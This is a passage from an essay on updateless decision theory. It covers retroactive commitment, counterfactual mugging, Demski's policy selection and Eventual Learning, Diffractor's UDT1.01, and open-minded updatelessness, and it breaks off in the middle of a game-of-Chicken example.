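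The causal reasoner's resolution is thus limited by when others learned about her, and the evidential reasoner's by what she has learned herself. Neither would choose to become an agent who pays Omega even if she first hears of the game when told that the coin landed tails. Anyone defending full retroactive commitment therefore needs an argument other than the stability argument, such as Meacham's appeal to cases or Fisher's appeal to the purpose of the concept of rationality.

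Son-of-CDT may not describe anyone who would actually make such a resolution. A reader of DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) pointed out that whatever adopts a decision theory probably had no clear allegiance to CDT beforehand. That seems true of most people. A person with no settled theory doesn't have to judge her first one by its causal effects, or by any other particular standard.

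### The exchange over Son-of-CDT

The same issue came up in the comments on Schmied's essay, which claims that anyone who makes the great commitment becomes, for all practical purposes, a functional decision theorist. A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky (Schmied's reply begins "Hi Eliezer"), answered that a CDT agent who makes such a commitment instead becomes Son-of-CDT, which "loses all precommitment races".

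The essay's blackmail example can illustrate the remark about losing. Omega knows an embarrassing secret and threatens to publish it unless you pay $100. Making the threat costs Omega a little, so it threatens only people it expects to pay. If Omega examines you after your resolution, it sees that you would refuse and leaves you alone. If it examined you earlier and has already sent the threat, Son-of-CDT treats Omega's forecast as settled and pays if keeping the secret is worth more than $100. A blackmailer who got his information early enough can therefore keep exploiting Son-of-CDT.

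Schmied replied that this hardly matters for humans, or for almost any agent that comes to see the point of the great commitment. It would matter only if somebody had predicted the earlier self accurately enough to tell whether she would later make the great commitment or adopt functional decision theory. The two are so similar that such a prediction is hard to imagine.

How fine the prediction has to be depends on the stakes. Let *a* be the probability that an early predictor filled the box if the agent will later honour old predictions, and *b* the probability that it did if she will honour only new ones. Judged from before the prediction, honouring old ones is better if

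(*a* − *b*) × contents of the opaque box > contents of the transparent box

With $1,000,000 and $1,000, a difference of just over 0.001 is enough. If the boxes held $3 and $2, the difference would have to be more than two thirds.

Schmied's reply is still convincing when applied to people. Friends and employers judge a person by her character and past conduct, and it is hard to see how they could have guessed, even slightly better than chance, which of two nearly identical resolutions she would make years later after reading an essay. In that case *a* equals *b*, and no stakes are high enough. The reply is weaker for software agents, because other agents may be able to read or run their programs.

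It also concerns only how often the two theories disagree, not which is right when they do. One commenter accepted that the practical difference was small but still thought it mattered in theory, because the modest kind of resolution rules out paying in many counterfactual muggings. The commenter saw an advantage in the resolution also avoiding the strangest updateless conclusions, such as that an agent might control whether it exists.

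Schmied originally made one exception for humans. Some researchers hope that agents in distant parts of the universe can cooperate without contact because they reason alike, and Schmied thought they might already be following strategies they would have agreed in advance to avoid. A reader suggested that evidential decision theory with precommitments could probably handle the case without looking back to the distant past. Schmied agreed and withdrew the exception, adding that the case was hard to tell apart from a prisoner's dilemma with a twin. In that dilemma, an agent doesn't need to be updateless and only has to reason correctly about how the twins' choices are linked. Another reader then defended a role for updatelessness in cooperation between distant agents, arguing that an agent that ignored enough of what it knew would no longer have reason to think its own values were common.

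### How much a vague resolution binds

Schmied describes the great commitment as tautologically good, since it asks people only to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Son-of-CDT suggests it could still be a mistake, because it may have been good to commit before the predictor came at nine but not good, by a causal reasoner's standards, to start acting that way at noon. A commenter argued that somebody could also punish people for having made the great commitment itself. Such a punisher responds to how people decide rather than to what they would do, which breaks the assumption of policy fairness that the case for choosing whole policies also relies on.

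The wording leaves even simple cases open. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. One reader wondered whether he had just committed himself to always demanding $9. That commitment would have worked well against people who give in, but badly against people who have resolved to refuse such a split.

Another commenter worried about locking in a bad commitment by mistake. Schmied answered that the resolution was deliberately vague and that this removes the danger, because if it turns out to imply something crazy, "you can just decide that you didn't mean anything like that".

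This reassurance creates a problem, because at the cash machine the hitchhiker would like to decide that her resolution never covered paying $1,000 to a stranger who can no longer help her. If she is free to do so, a driver who can predict her will also predict her reinterpretation and leave her in the desert. The resolution binds her only if something other than her present wishes fixes its meaning. She may reasonably revise her account of which commitments were good from the earlier vantage point, but the size of the bill is not a reason to do so.

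The commitment needn't bind perfectly. Suppose the detour costs the driver $400, and she can tell that her passenger will talk herself out of paying the $1,000 with probability *e*. The driver's expected payment is 1,000 × (1 − *e*) dollars, so she will still stop as long as *e* is below 0.6.

The hardest test is a case Schmied adapts from the philosopher Will MacAskill. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two boxes. The right box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left box either is empty or contains a bomb that will burn you to death. Omega, now long dead, put a bomb in the left box if it predicted that you would take the right box on seeing the bomb. It makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. You look in the left box and see a bomb.

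From the earlier vantage point, a policy of taking the left box anyway carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death and otherwise no loss. A policy of taking the right box makes the cleaning almost certain. So unless burning to death is more than about a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning, the agent would have committed to the left box. Retroactive commitment requires her to take it and die, although nobody will ever predict her again.

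Schmied accepts this and says the great commitment clearly covers the case, but treats whether anyone could go through with it as an empirical question. That is hard to reconcile with the assurance that one can drop any crazy implications later, since few implications could look crazier than this one. One reader said he would pay a few hundred dollars to honour a past commitment, or forgo a larger sum that he didn't need to live on, but if honouring it meant burning to death, "my past self is on his own". A resolution with that limit would still get him out of the desert. It would leave him worse off only in the rare problems where a predictor responds to whether he would die to keep a commitment, and he acknowledged that loss.

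The bomb case is a real problem for Meacham, whose theory calls taking the bomb *rational* and depends on our intuitions about cases. It is less of a problem for someone who keeps a limited resolution because it is useful. Her difficulty is saying where the limit lies before she knows what it will save her.

### Cooperating on the fly

DiGiovanni questions whether an agent can get the benefit of a commitment without having made it. In an example from Nate Soares, Alice and Bob know that a market will offer them one of two trades, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. They can't make side payments. If both will accept whichever trade comes up, each has an expected gain of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1 = $499,999.50.

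CDT agents could commit to this in advance, but Soares's agents supposedly have the advantage of being able to cooperate without foreseeing the offer. DiGiovanni replies that if Bob had already committed to his decision theory, he did commit in advance, and a CDT agent could have made a similar commitment. If Bob adopts the theory only now, on learning that he is the one who stands to lose $1, DiGiovanni argues that we need a separate argument that his decision and Alice's are so closely linked that one settles the other. It isn't enough that both nominally follow the same theory, because they may model the problem or approximate the theory differently.

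The first half of the dilemma seems right, though Bob's general commitment needs much less foresight than a commitment to this particular trade, which is a large advantage for a bounded agent. But a CDT agent can make a general commitment too, so the advantage comes from the commitment being general rather than from the theory.

The second half requires more than Bob needs in this example. Let *a* be the probability that Alice would accept a loss of $1 if Bob does, and *b* the probability that she would if he doesn't. Accepting is better for Bob, judged from before the offer, as long as *a* − *b* is more than one in a million. If one side gained $3 and the other lost $2, *a* − *b* would have to be more than two thirds. DiGiovanni's demand for a close link is reasonable in that case, and the fact that both people follow the same theory isn't enough to meet it.

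DiGiovanni also doubts that a late choice tells the agent anything about earlier predictions. Soares describes a job candidate who should resolve to be bold, because a person who knows she will be bold has a confident manner. DiGiovanni agrees, but explains this as ordinary causation, in which the resolution changes her manner and that impresses the interviewer. If she has already come across as shy, she can't cancel the impression by acting boldly for the sake of a decision theory. This argument is usually called the *Tickle Defence*. An agent who already knows her own inclinations and reasons learns nothing more from her act about their other effects.

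If the driver judged the sleeping passenger by a general air of honesty, and she pays because she is honest, the driver was responding to the trait that makes her pay. But if she pays only because of an argument she first read in the city, her face could not have revealed that reason, and she would be honouring a forecast that did not take it into account.

In the comments, DiGiovanni also argues that an agent benefits from being someone others treat better once they have observed her, but not from doing what would have helped if they had been able to observe her. An agent who pays Omega in a true one-off, with no earlier chance to influence its prediction, only loses money. The other commenter points out that an agent who doesn't know which muggings are coming has reason to adopt a broad policy of paying. DiGiovanni could accept that, because the agent would adopt the policy early enough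 for others to respond to it.

An older view holds that a commitment can never come late. A deterministic agent's program and observations determine what it will do in any situation, so it is either committed or not from the start. When it seems to commit itself, it only discovers what it was going to do. On this view, an agent who wishes she could go back and commit herself to an act should just do it, and if she does, she was always the sort of agent who would.

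People who have tried to keep resolutions may find this unconvincing. Someone can consider a demanding plan at ten o'clock, adopt it at half past, and follow it at eleven, even though she would have lost her nerve if tested at ten. What she would do if tested at ten and what she will do at eleven are different facts, and both could follow from the same program. A predictor who examines her at ten has to work out that she will adopt the plan in order to predict what she will do at eleven.

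The older view is helpful because it makes the date of the resolution less important than what the predictor could foresee. It doesn't help a CDT agent decide, since her program may equally have contained two-boxing from the start. The program alone also isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. If Bob will cooperate only because he happens to read an essay on Tuesday, someone who studied every line of his program on Monday but didn't know about the essay could not have known that he would cooperate.

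## How much to learn before fixing a policy

An agent that fixes its policy early has to rely on its beliefs at that time, which may be badly wrong. If it waits, its beliefs will improve, but by then it may have learned the fact that makes it unwilling to pay.

Omega's game can show both dangers. Suppose Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, with even for heads and odd for tails. At first, the agent thinks she is equally likely to meet Omega or No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega. After three hours of thought, she works out from what she already knew that the probability of meeting No-mega is only 0.01. After ten hours, she finishes calculating the digit and finds that it is odd.

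At the start, paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475 and refusing is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, so she would settle on refusing. Between the third hour and the tenth, paying is worth about $4,900 and refusing $100, so she would settle on paying. After the tenth hour, paying loses her $100. The best time to fix her policy is therefore between the third hour and the tenth. But if she could calculate the digit in two hours, there would be no good time to fix it. When she starts thinking, she doesn't know how long either discovery will take.

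### Between updating on nothing and updating on everything

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on a formal version of this problem, describes a range of possible agents. At one end, a completely updateless agent chooses a course of action based on its present beliefs and never revises that choice. At the other end, CDT and EDT agents update on everything they learn. Agents in between update on some facts but not others. They can't all be ranked by how updateless they are, because one agent might ignore the results of coin tosses and another might ignore digits of pi.

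Soto claims that only the completely updateless agent is stable, in the sense that it never does better by having a way to bind itself. It's easy to see why. Take any fact on which an agent will update. Omega could base its game on that fact, and before learning it the agent would be willing to pay for a binding commitment. (A CDT agent who foresees that it will refuse Omega, and plans accordingly, counts as consistent in one sense that philosophers use. It would still buy the commitment.)

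An updateless agent can still learn things. Its policy might be to calculate the digit, give the right answer if a quizmaster asks for it, and pay Omega regardless of the digit. If the agent knew every situation in which the digit could matter, it could write a policy like this and lose nothing by calculating it. Soto's trade-off arises because a bounded agent doesn't know all these situations. It has to decide how much to let its later actions depend on information it doesn't have yet, and it may decide badly.

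Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then choosing which information to use, because that choice would depend on what she had learned. If she knows that the digit is odd, for example, she is $100 better off letting that information count. She could prevent this by choosing beforehand which information to use, but then she would again be fixing a policy early.

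Another natural idea is to ignore observations, such as the fall of a coin, but update on calculations. An agent like this never has a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse Omega once it had worked out the digit of pi, but one of Soto's readers accepted that because such games are probably rare. Soto doubts there is a sharp boundary between observations and calculations. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski (2019) still thinks it is worth being updateless about coins and says updatelessness doesn't seem to make sense for logic, but he is uncomfortable treating the two so differently. Dai's list of open problems with his own theory, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, includes the difficulty of making the theory work for logical facts.

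### A short run to choose the policy, a long run to use it

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, describes an agent that is updateless about calculations to an adjustable degree. It uses a logical inductor, which works like a betting market where simple programs trade claims such as "this digit of pi is even" and the prices serve as probabilities. Programs that spot real patterns make money and gain influence over prices, so the probabilities improve as the market runs. But an agent that just acts on the latest prices will refuse Omega once the market has worked out the digit. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists this lack of updatelessness about calculations as one of its two obstacles.

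Let P_*n* be the market's probabilities after *n* steps. Demski's method, called *policy selection*, works as follows:

1. Run the market for *f*(*n*) steps, where *f*(*n*) is much smaller than *n*.
2. Use these early probabilities to choose the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that takes the later probabilities, P_*n*, and returns an action.
3. Run the market for the full *n* steps and do what the chosen policy says.

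If *f*(*n*) is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, for example, an agent that can run for a million steps chooses its policy after about 20 and uses the rest to work out what the policy requires. Every so often it picks a policy at random to learn how well the others would perform. It also has to add new policies to its list slowly, because otherwise it would have poor estimates for most of them and would tend to choose the ones it had overestimated.

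Demski works through several problems that simpler agents get wrong. In the easiest, the agent chooses between taking $5 and taking $10. An agent that reasons about its own behaviour can come to believe that taking the $10 would be disastrous. If it therefore never takes the $10, it never learns that it was wrong. The random trials correct this. In Omega's game, the agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard for the market to calculate in the early run.

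In a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent can work out exactly what the predictor has done, so it is tempted to take both boxes, and even the weaker predictor can foresee this. An agent using policy selection gets the million if its early run is short enough for the predictor to reproduce. At that stage, the agent hasn't yet worked out what is in the box, but it can see that the predictor will reward a policy of taking one box.

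Policy selection also resists a kind of blackmail. A reliable predictor sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000 only if a rare disaster has struck her house and she won't pay, or if there has been no disaster and she will. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there was no disaster. If the disaster has a 1% chance, people who would pay get the letter 99% of the time and lose $990 on average, while people who wouldn't pay lose nothing to the blackmailer. Both groups have the same chance of disaster. The early run takes place before any letter arrives, so the agent compares the two policies and chooses not to pay.

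In another case, the agent's creator examined its program and ran it only because it would predictably plant flowers. Planting them is a nuisance for the agent, but never having existed would be worse. An agent that uses policy selection plants the flowers if it doesn't yet know that it exists when it chooses its policy. This doesn't work if the agent's starting assumptions already include its own existence, because it then knows too much from the start.

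### The troll on the bridge

Policy selection probably fails on the Troll Bridge problem. The agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge. But if it crosses as a random trial, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

Demski gives a sketch of a proof that the agent will learn never to cross except in a random trial:

1. Suppose the early market had a proof that crossing leads to 0.
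2. The agent would then choose a policy of staying put, so it would cross only in a random trial.
3. In a random trial the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing would indeed lead to 0.
4. Therefore, if the agent can prove that crossing leads to 0, crossing leads to 0.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, applies to step 4. If a sufficiently powerful proof system can prove that a claim would be true if it were provable, it can prove the claim itself. The agent can follow this whole argument, so it proves that crossing leads to 0 and stays put, although it could have crossed safely.

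Shortening the early run only delays the problem. As long as *f*(*n*) keeps growing, the market will eventually find the proof. Demski hadn't checked the details. In the comments, Paul Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money really wanted to cross. Demski expected that trader to lose its money as soon as the proof appeared, but agreed that somebody should check.

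### Why it is hard to know when to stop

The more general difficulty is choosing *f*. If it grows slowly, the agent can be updateless about more facts, because the early market won't have worked them out. But the agent also chooses its policy from cruder beliefs and takes longer to reach sensible ones. With the logarithm in the example above, giving the early run ten more steps requires a full run 1,024 times as long. Demski regards this as a real trade-off and calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on where to stop.

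Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for problems like Omega's at the start and deciding then how to handle them. Demski replied that the market's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise such problems. Logical inductors have excellent long-run properties, but the theory guarantees almost nothing about their early probabilities.

Richard Ngo asked why the agent couldn't use an even shorter run to decide how to use the short one. Soto answered that each extra level gives some protection against learning too much, but leaves more of the decision to a chooser that knows even less. He concluded that no solution works for every agent in every environment. An agent could know exactly which information to ignore only if it had already thought about that information or had a lucky prior.

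An agent could also decide how long to think as it goes along, which is the idea behind UDT 2, a later version of Dai's theory. Choosing early does no harm if one of the choices is to wait. The agent in the first example would benefit from deciding at the start to think for another five hours before choosing a policy. But to see that, she has to know that her estimate for No-mega is unreliable and that she won't have calculated the digit within those five hours. According to *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, early beliefs must at least reflect how poor they are. This is a much weaker requirement than knowing the right answer, but a logical inductor doesn't guarantee it.

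### Which past self should decide?

Policy selection uses a single vantage point for everything, whereas UDT1.01, a theory by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, sets the vantage point separately for each effect of an action.

Diffractor begins by explaining why no bounded agent can be completely updateless. An agent can plan for some observations by writing a table of responses. But to fill in the table she has to calculate, for example, how much a reputation for keeping secrets would be worth to her, and the results of such calculations are also observations. She could add them to the table, but filling in the larger table would require further calculations. At some point she has to react to results she hasn't planned for.

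She therefore has to decide whose beliefs to use. Diffractor says she should defer to the most recent past self who could have bound her present choice and had a view about the result, but hadn't yet seen how things turned out. In the pi example, that is her self just before the tenth hour. That self knows that No-megas are rare but not that the digit is odd, so the agent pays.

Diffractor considers four other selves to whom she might defer, and rejects them all:

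- *The self she would have been if the digit were even.* There may be no fact about what she would believe if mathematics were different. That self also isn't in her past, so it had no power to bind her.
- *Her future self.* She doesn't yet know what she will believe.
- *A more recent past self.* After the tenth hour, she already knows that the digit is odd and sees no point in paying. Her earlier selves, who had more power to commit her, wouldn't want her to reason that way.
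- *A more distant past self.* In the first hour, she would say that she could learn more and still commit later, so she would pass the decision on.

The agent should use the beliefs of different selves for different effects. For ordinary consequences, such as having $1,000 less to spend, she uses her present beliefs. For effects on earlier events, such as the driver's decision to stop, she uses the beliefs of the self who stood to gain or lose by them, here the one still in the desert. For effects in a branch that never happened, she uses the beliefs of the last self who didn't know which branch she was in.

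She then adds these effects together, so an earlier judgement can be outweighed. A promise made when one life was at stake needn't hold if the whole world turns out to be, though she should also look for a way to keep it that sacrifices little. This makes a commitment less rigid than a policy fixed for life. But a hitchhiker who owes $1,000 couldn't use the rule to avoid paying, because what she now wants to spend the money on matters little compared with her life.

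The argument for using the *most recent* suitable self assumes that an action is worth at least as much if the agent leaves the choice for later as if she commits to it now. This is false when the other party can see a commitment but can't predict what she would do without one, as with a driver who could read contracts but not faces. An early commitment then has value of its own, so Diffractor adds a correction to the sum for such cases.

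The theory also requires less bookkeeping. An agent who sees one of two things in each of 20 rounds can end up in any of about a million situations. She needs about a trillion numbers to record how each action in each situation affects every other situation. If she records only how each future action affects her expected utility now, she needs about a million. A person does something similar when she judges that keeping secrets is generally worthwhile, without listing the occasions when it will be. The number of situations still doubles with each round. Diffractor would like to group similar ones but knows of no principled way to do it.

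UDT1.01 answers the question of when to stop much better than policy selection does, because it can have different stopping points for different facts. But it doesn't remove the trade-off. If the agent calculates the digit in the second hour, the last self who didn't know it still thinks No-mega is as likely as Omega, and she refuses. If the agent first heard of Omega after learning the digit, there may be no past self with a view. Diffractor hoped to use logical inductors that implicitly assign probabilities to a vast number of possibilities, so that an agent could consult those probabilities afterwards. But UDT1.01 didn't work when Diffractor tried to build it on a logical inductor, and the proof that it does well needs strong assumptions.

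### A hundred dollars every week

So far the agent has been looking for the right moment to stop learning. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) questions whether she should ever stop for good.

Suppose Omega tosses its coin and tells you it came up tails, and you pay the $100. A week later it comes back and asks for another $100 on the basis of the same toss. It explains that it will return every week forever. If the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000 every week that you would have paid on tails.

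Under the prior, each week's payment is worth $4,950, just as the first was, so an updateless agent keeps paying for ever. After a hundred weeks, it has paid $10,000 because of a toss it lost almost two years earlier. Demski expects many people who would pay once to feel foolish by then. He expects even more to feel foolish if Omega uses a digit of pi, since an odd digit will never become even.

A reader objected that the weekly game is much like a single game with a recurring payment, so someone who thinks the first payment is rational has no new reason to stop paying. Demski agreed that the example mainly convinces people who already share the intuition. His other example, Lizard World, is a better argument.

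### Lizard World

Imagine that before you knew anything about the world, you thought you were equally likely to find yourself on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. You then find yourself on Earth, where Omega asks you for $100.

Let *q* be the prior probability of Lizard World and *L* the reward, in dollars. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − *q*), and one of refusing is worth *L* × *q*. If *q* is one half, an updateless agent refuses whenever *L* is more than 4,950. Even if *q* is one in a million, it refuses when *L* is more than about 5 billion.

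The sum has the same form as the one for No-mega. But in that case the agent might still meet No-mega, whereas here she already knows that she isn't in Lizard World. A CDT or EDT agent would stop considering the lizards as soon as she saw that she was on Earth. The updateless agent gives them as much weight as she did at the start, however long she looks around.

According to Demski, people who say that an updateless agent pays Omega are assuming that nothing else in its prior interferes. This is a large assumption for an agent that has to learn what kind of world it lives in, because learning requires a broad prior that gives some probability to a great many worlds, including some very strange ones.

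In the comments, one reader asked whether this problem was special to updateless agents, since an ordinary Bayesian might also avoid apples all her life in case God rewards her for it after death. Demski accepted the comparison but thought the problem was worse for updateless agents. That seems right, because the apple-avoider acts on a belief that may still be true of her own world.

Another reader suggested that every Lizard World might have an opposite that punishes the same behaviour, so their effects would cancel. Demski admitted he had overstated his case, but he still thought such possibilities would often influence an agent with a broad prior more than its knowledge of its own world would. They would all cancel exactly only by coincidence, and with large enough rewards, a small imbalance is enough to influence the agent.

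### Learning eventually

Demski proposes a condition called *Eventual Learning*. Let P_*t* be the beliefs the agent would have at time *t* if it updated on everything it had observed. At time *t*, the agent chooses as an updateless agent would if its prior were

P_*f*(*t*)

where *f*(*t*) may lag behind *t* but must grow without limit. The agent can ignore any particular fact for a long time, but not for ever.

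Suppose that *f*(*t*) = *t*/2, where *t* is the agent's age in weeks, and that she hears about tails in week 50. In week 100 she starts to act on what she knew in week 50, which includes the result, so she stops paying Omega. By then she has paid 50 times, a total of $5,000.

She reacts differently if Omega tosses a new coin every week. In week 100 she acts on what she knew in week 50, when she didn't know how week 100's coin would land, so she pays. The same is true in week 1,000. She can keep gaining an average of $4,950 a week, because each new result is too recent for her to use. She also eventually stops taking Lizard World into account, because the fact that she lives on Earth becomes old enough to use.

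Omega can foresee that she will stop paying for the old coin, so if the coin had come up heads, she would have received $10,000 a week for only 50 weeks. An agent that paid for ever would have kept receiving it. Judged from before the toss, Eventual Learning gives up every payment after the fiftieth.

The condition also doesn't specify how fast the agent must learn. With *f*(*t*) = *t*, the agent is an ordinary updater and never pays. If *f*(*t*) is the base-2 logarithm of *t*, the agent doesn't start using news from week 50 until 2^50 weeks have passed, or about 22 trillion years. Demski wants learning slow enough that the agent still pays for new coins, but he offers Eventual Learning mainly to show that updateless agents can fail to learn. He doesn't claim that every rational agent must satisfy it.

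He also sketches a way to decide how often to pay. Imagine that the heads branch and the tails branch are two people bargaining over a policy. In the theory of bargaining developed by John Nash, they should choose the agreement that makes the *product* of their gains as large as possible. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will come only five times:

| Times you pay | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
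|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

An agent that maximised the average would pay all five times, but the product is largest if you pay twice. The sketch makes sense of the feeling that one payment is reasonable and a lifetime of them isn't. But, as Demski recognises, the tails branch has no reason to bargain, because the heads branch has nothing to give it in return. He can only suggest that the payments might be part of a larger agreement in which each branch gains something.

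### Can a prior be mistaken?

Demski imagines a critic who defends full updatelessness, partly with the stability argument that any updating gives the agent a motive to rewrite itself. Demski replies that an updateless agent may have such a motive too. If its prior is broad and foolish, it might well notice that it has a problem with learning and rewrite itself to fix the problem.

The critic also argues that an updateless agent lets Lizard World affect it only when it has good reason, since the lizards' reward is worth the sacrifice according to the agent's prior. Demski answers that the prior may be wrong, so a good reason according to the prior isn't necessarily a good reason.

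It is hard to see how an agent could think this about its own prior. If Alice could write down a better set of probabilities, she would presumably have adopted them already. But she can trust probabilities that she can't write down. She may think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more, or expect her own beliefs to be more accurate next year. In symbols, she satisfies

P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = *y*) = *y*

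so if she learns that Bob gives X a probability of 0.9, she will too.

The critic replies that this calls for no change of prior. Alice can treat Bob's probabilities as one more observation and make a policy for responding to them. But she would then have to consider every set of beliefs Bob might have, and Bob's mind may be at least as large as hers. Adopting better beliefs when she finds them may take a bounded agent far less effort than planning a response to all the beliefs she might find.

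Demski doesn't want his case to rest on computing power alone, because full updatelessness would then remain the ideal. He imagines that we are building an AI that knows exactly what humans value, and that we must choose its prior. The critic recommends using our own. But we have narrowed our prior down to two candidates and can't tell which is right, though the AI will be able to. If the AI is updateless about this question, it will keep compromising with the wrong candidate even after identifying the right one, perhaps with catastrophic results. The critic agrees that the AI should learn. Demski replies that we are in the same position, since we are also still working out which prior to use.

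A reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objected that an ordinary updateless agent can handle this with a policy of finding out which candidate is right and acting on it. Demski answers with the example of an agent that doesn't know whether it should produce rainbows or puppies, and gives each an even chance. If rainbows are right, filling the universe with them is worth 100. If puppies are right, filling it with puppies is worth 90. The agent will discover which world it is in.

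The reader's point holds if each hypothesis is concerned only with the world in which it is true. Demski then considers "nosy neighbours", hypotheses that also care about what happens in the other world. If the rainbow hypothesis is true, rainbows are worth 100 in each of the two worlds, and if the puppy hypothesis is true, puppies are worth 90 in each. On these assumptions, the four policies have the following expected values:

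| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Make whatever is right in the world you find | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever is wrong in the world you find | 0 | 95 |

Learning is the best policy with ordinary hypotheses, but with nosy neighbours the best policy is to make rainbows whatever the agent discovers. The reader wondered whether such hypotheses made sense. Demski thought they could, but said his argument didn't depend on it, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense and the agent needs to learn in order to get rid of it.

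This is a good reply to the claim that an updateless agent can always learn by making learning its policy, but it doesn't show that changing one's prior is safe. Another commenter objected that somebody could punish an agent for revising its view of the correct prior, just as Omega in effect punishes people for updating on tails. There is no general way to tell in advance which updates are safe, so the commenter recommended studying the particular priors and environments of real agents.

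Demski thought an agent could get some of the benefits of commitment without sacrificing too much by paying Omega a limited number of times. The commenter answered that for any single payment, the agent must either take the result into account or ignore it. Both are right. An agent can't get the benefits of both choices from the same payment, but over many payments it can get some of each, which is better than losing either entirely.

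An agent that does this needs two sets of probabilities, one for its current beliefs and another, its prior, for judging its policies. *Coherent Care* suggests making the prior a part of the agent's changing state, alongside its current beliefs. The agent could then correct a prior that gave too much weight to lizards without letting how the coin landed decide whether it pays.

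## When a commitment turns out to have missed a possibility

The agent who took the lizards into account gave a strange possibility too much weight. A bounded agent can also overlook a possibility, and realise after committing that considering it would have changed her decision.

Ordinary learning can't repair a commitment like that. When an agent learns some fact E, she normally replaces her probability for each claim X with

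P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E)

This only moves probability around among possibilities she has already considered. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, gives the example of your friend Jan. You think she is a liberal with probability 3/12, a centrist with probability 2/12 and a conservative with probability 7/12. If you learn that she isn't a conservative, the formula gives you 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist. Now suppose you learn nothing about Jan, but it occurs to you that she might be a leftist. You never gave that a probability, and the three old probabilities already add up to 1, so the formula will never give the new possibility a share, however much evidence you put into it.

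An agent can decide today what to do if a coin lands tails, but she can't make a specific plan for a possibility she hasn't thought of. As Pettigrew points out, she can't ask how she would respond to a particular new possibility without already having thought of it. Even a whole policy chosen at her creation doesn't cover possibilities she hadn't thought of when she chose it.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count a person as unaware of a possibility if she couldn't bring it into her decision without more evidence or reflection. Their examples include the people who built Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904 without considering the climate, and a conservationist who releases a moth to eat an invasive cactus without wondering whether it will also eat the native plants. The conservationist might have thought of this with another hour. By this definition, a bounded agent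 who must decide quickly is unaware of a great deal that she could easily understand.

As a precaution, an agent can add "something I haven't thought of" to her list of possibilities and give it some probability. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this entry can cover everything she has missed, because if she can't describe the remaining possibilities, she can hardly have a clear idea of "all the other ways the world might be". They accept a more modest entry for whatever she suspects she has left out. Such an entry might make her more cautious about committing, though she would have to guess how well each policy would do in a situation she can't describe. It also doesn't help her decide what to do with an existing commitment once she thinks of a specific new possibility.

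### Keeping the plan or choosing again

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin describe two ways an agent can respond when its commitment turns out to have missed a possibility. They worry that early AI systems might commit before considering enough possibilities, out of fear that others will commit first.

A *closed-mindedly updateless* agent carries on with the policy she chose, as though the new possibility had never occurred to her. This makes her consistent over time, but the policy may be terrible. Sometimes she can't follow it. For example, if she learns that the rules of a board game forbid the move she had planned, she has to do something else, such as make the most similar legal move.

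An *open-mindedly updateless* agent chooses again, as follows:

1. She asks what prior she should have had at the start if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now.
2. She looks for the policy with the highest expected utility by that prior, among the policies that fit what she has already done.
3. She follows that policy from then on, until she becomes aware of something else.

The new prior includes the new possibility, but not the observations she has made since the start. Suppose Omega has asked her for $100 after tails, and it occurs to her for the first time that there might be a No-mega, who rewards people for refusing. If she decides she should have given No-mega a probability of more than about a third, she refuses to pay. She doesn't refuse merely because the coin landed tails, so an open-minded agent is still updateless about the coin.

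Meacham's rule, which ranks strategies by the agent's initial probabilities, could accommodate new possibilities in the same way. Demski's later defence of open-minded updatelessness also addresses priors that are mistaken rather than incomplete.

### Alice plays Chicken

Macé and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor forecasts her policy perfectly and moves first, either swerving or daring (going straight). Alice sees his move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash.

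A normal predictor does whatever is best for himself given Alice's policy. If she would swerve on seeing him dare, he dares and she gets −1. If she would dare anyway, he swerves and she gets 0. So Alice plans to always dare. If he did dare, she would be better off swerving, but she expects her policy to stop him from daring.

The predictor dares anyway. Alice had given this probability zero, so she can't update on it without dividing by zero. She then thinks of a new explanation, that he may be a "crazy" predictor who dares whatever her policy is. She might instead have wondered whether she had seen correctly. A "crazy" predictor can be rational. He might prefer crashing to giving way, or he might have committed himself to an idea of fairness Alice had never heard of. The category also includes a predictor who dares by mistake.

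Let *p* be the prior probability that Alice now thinks she should have given to the crazy type. If her policy is always to dare, she gets 0 from a normal predictor and −10 from a crazy one:

(1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*

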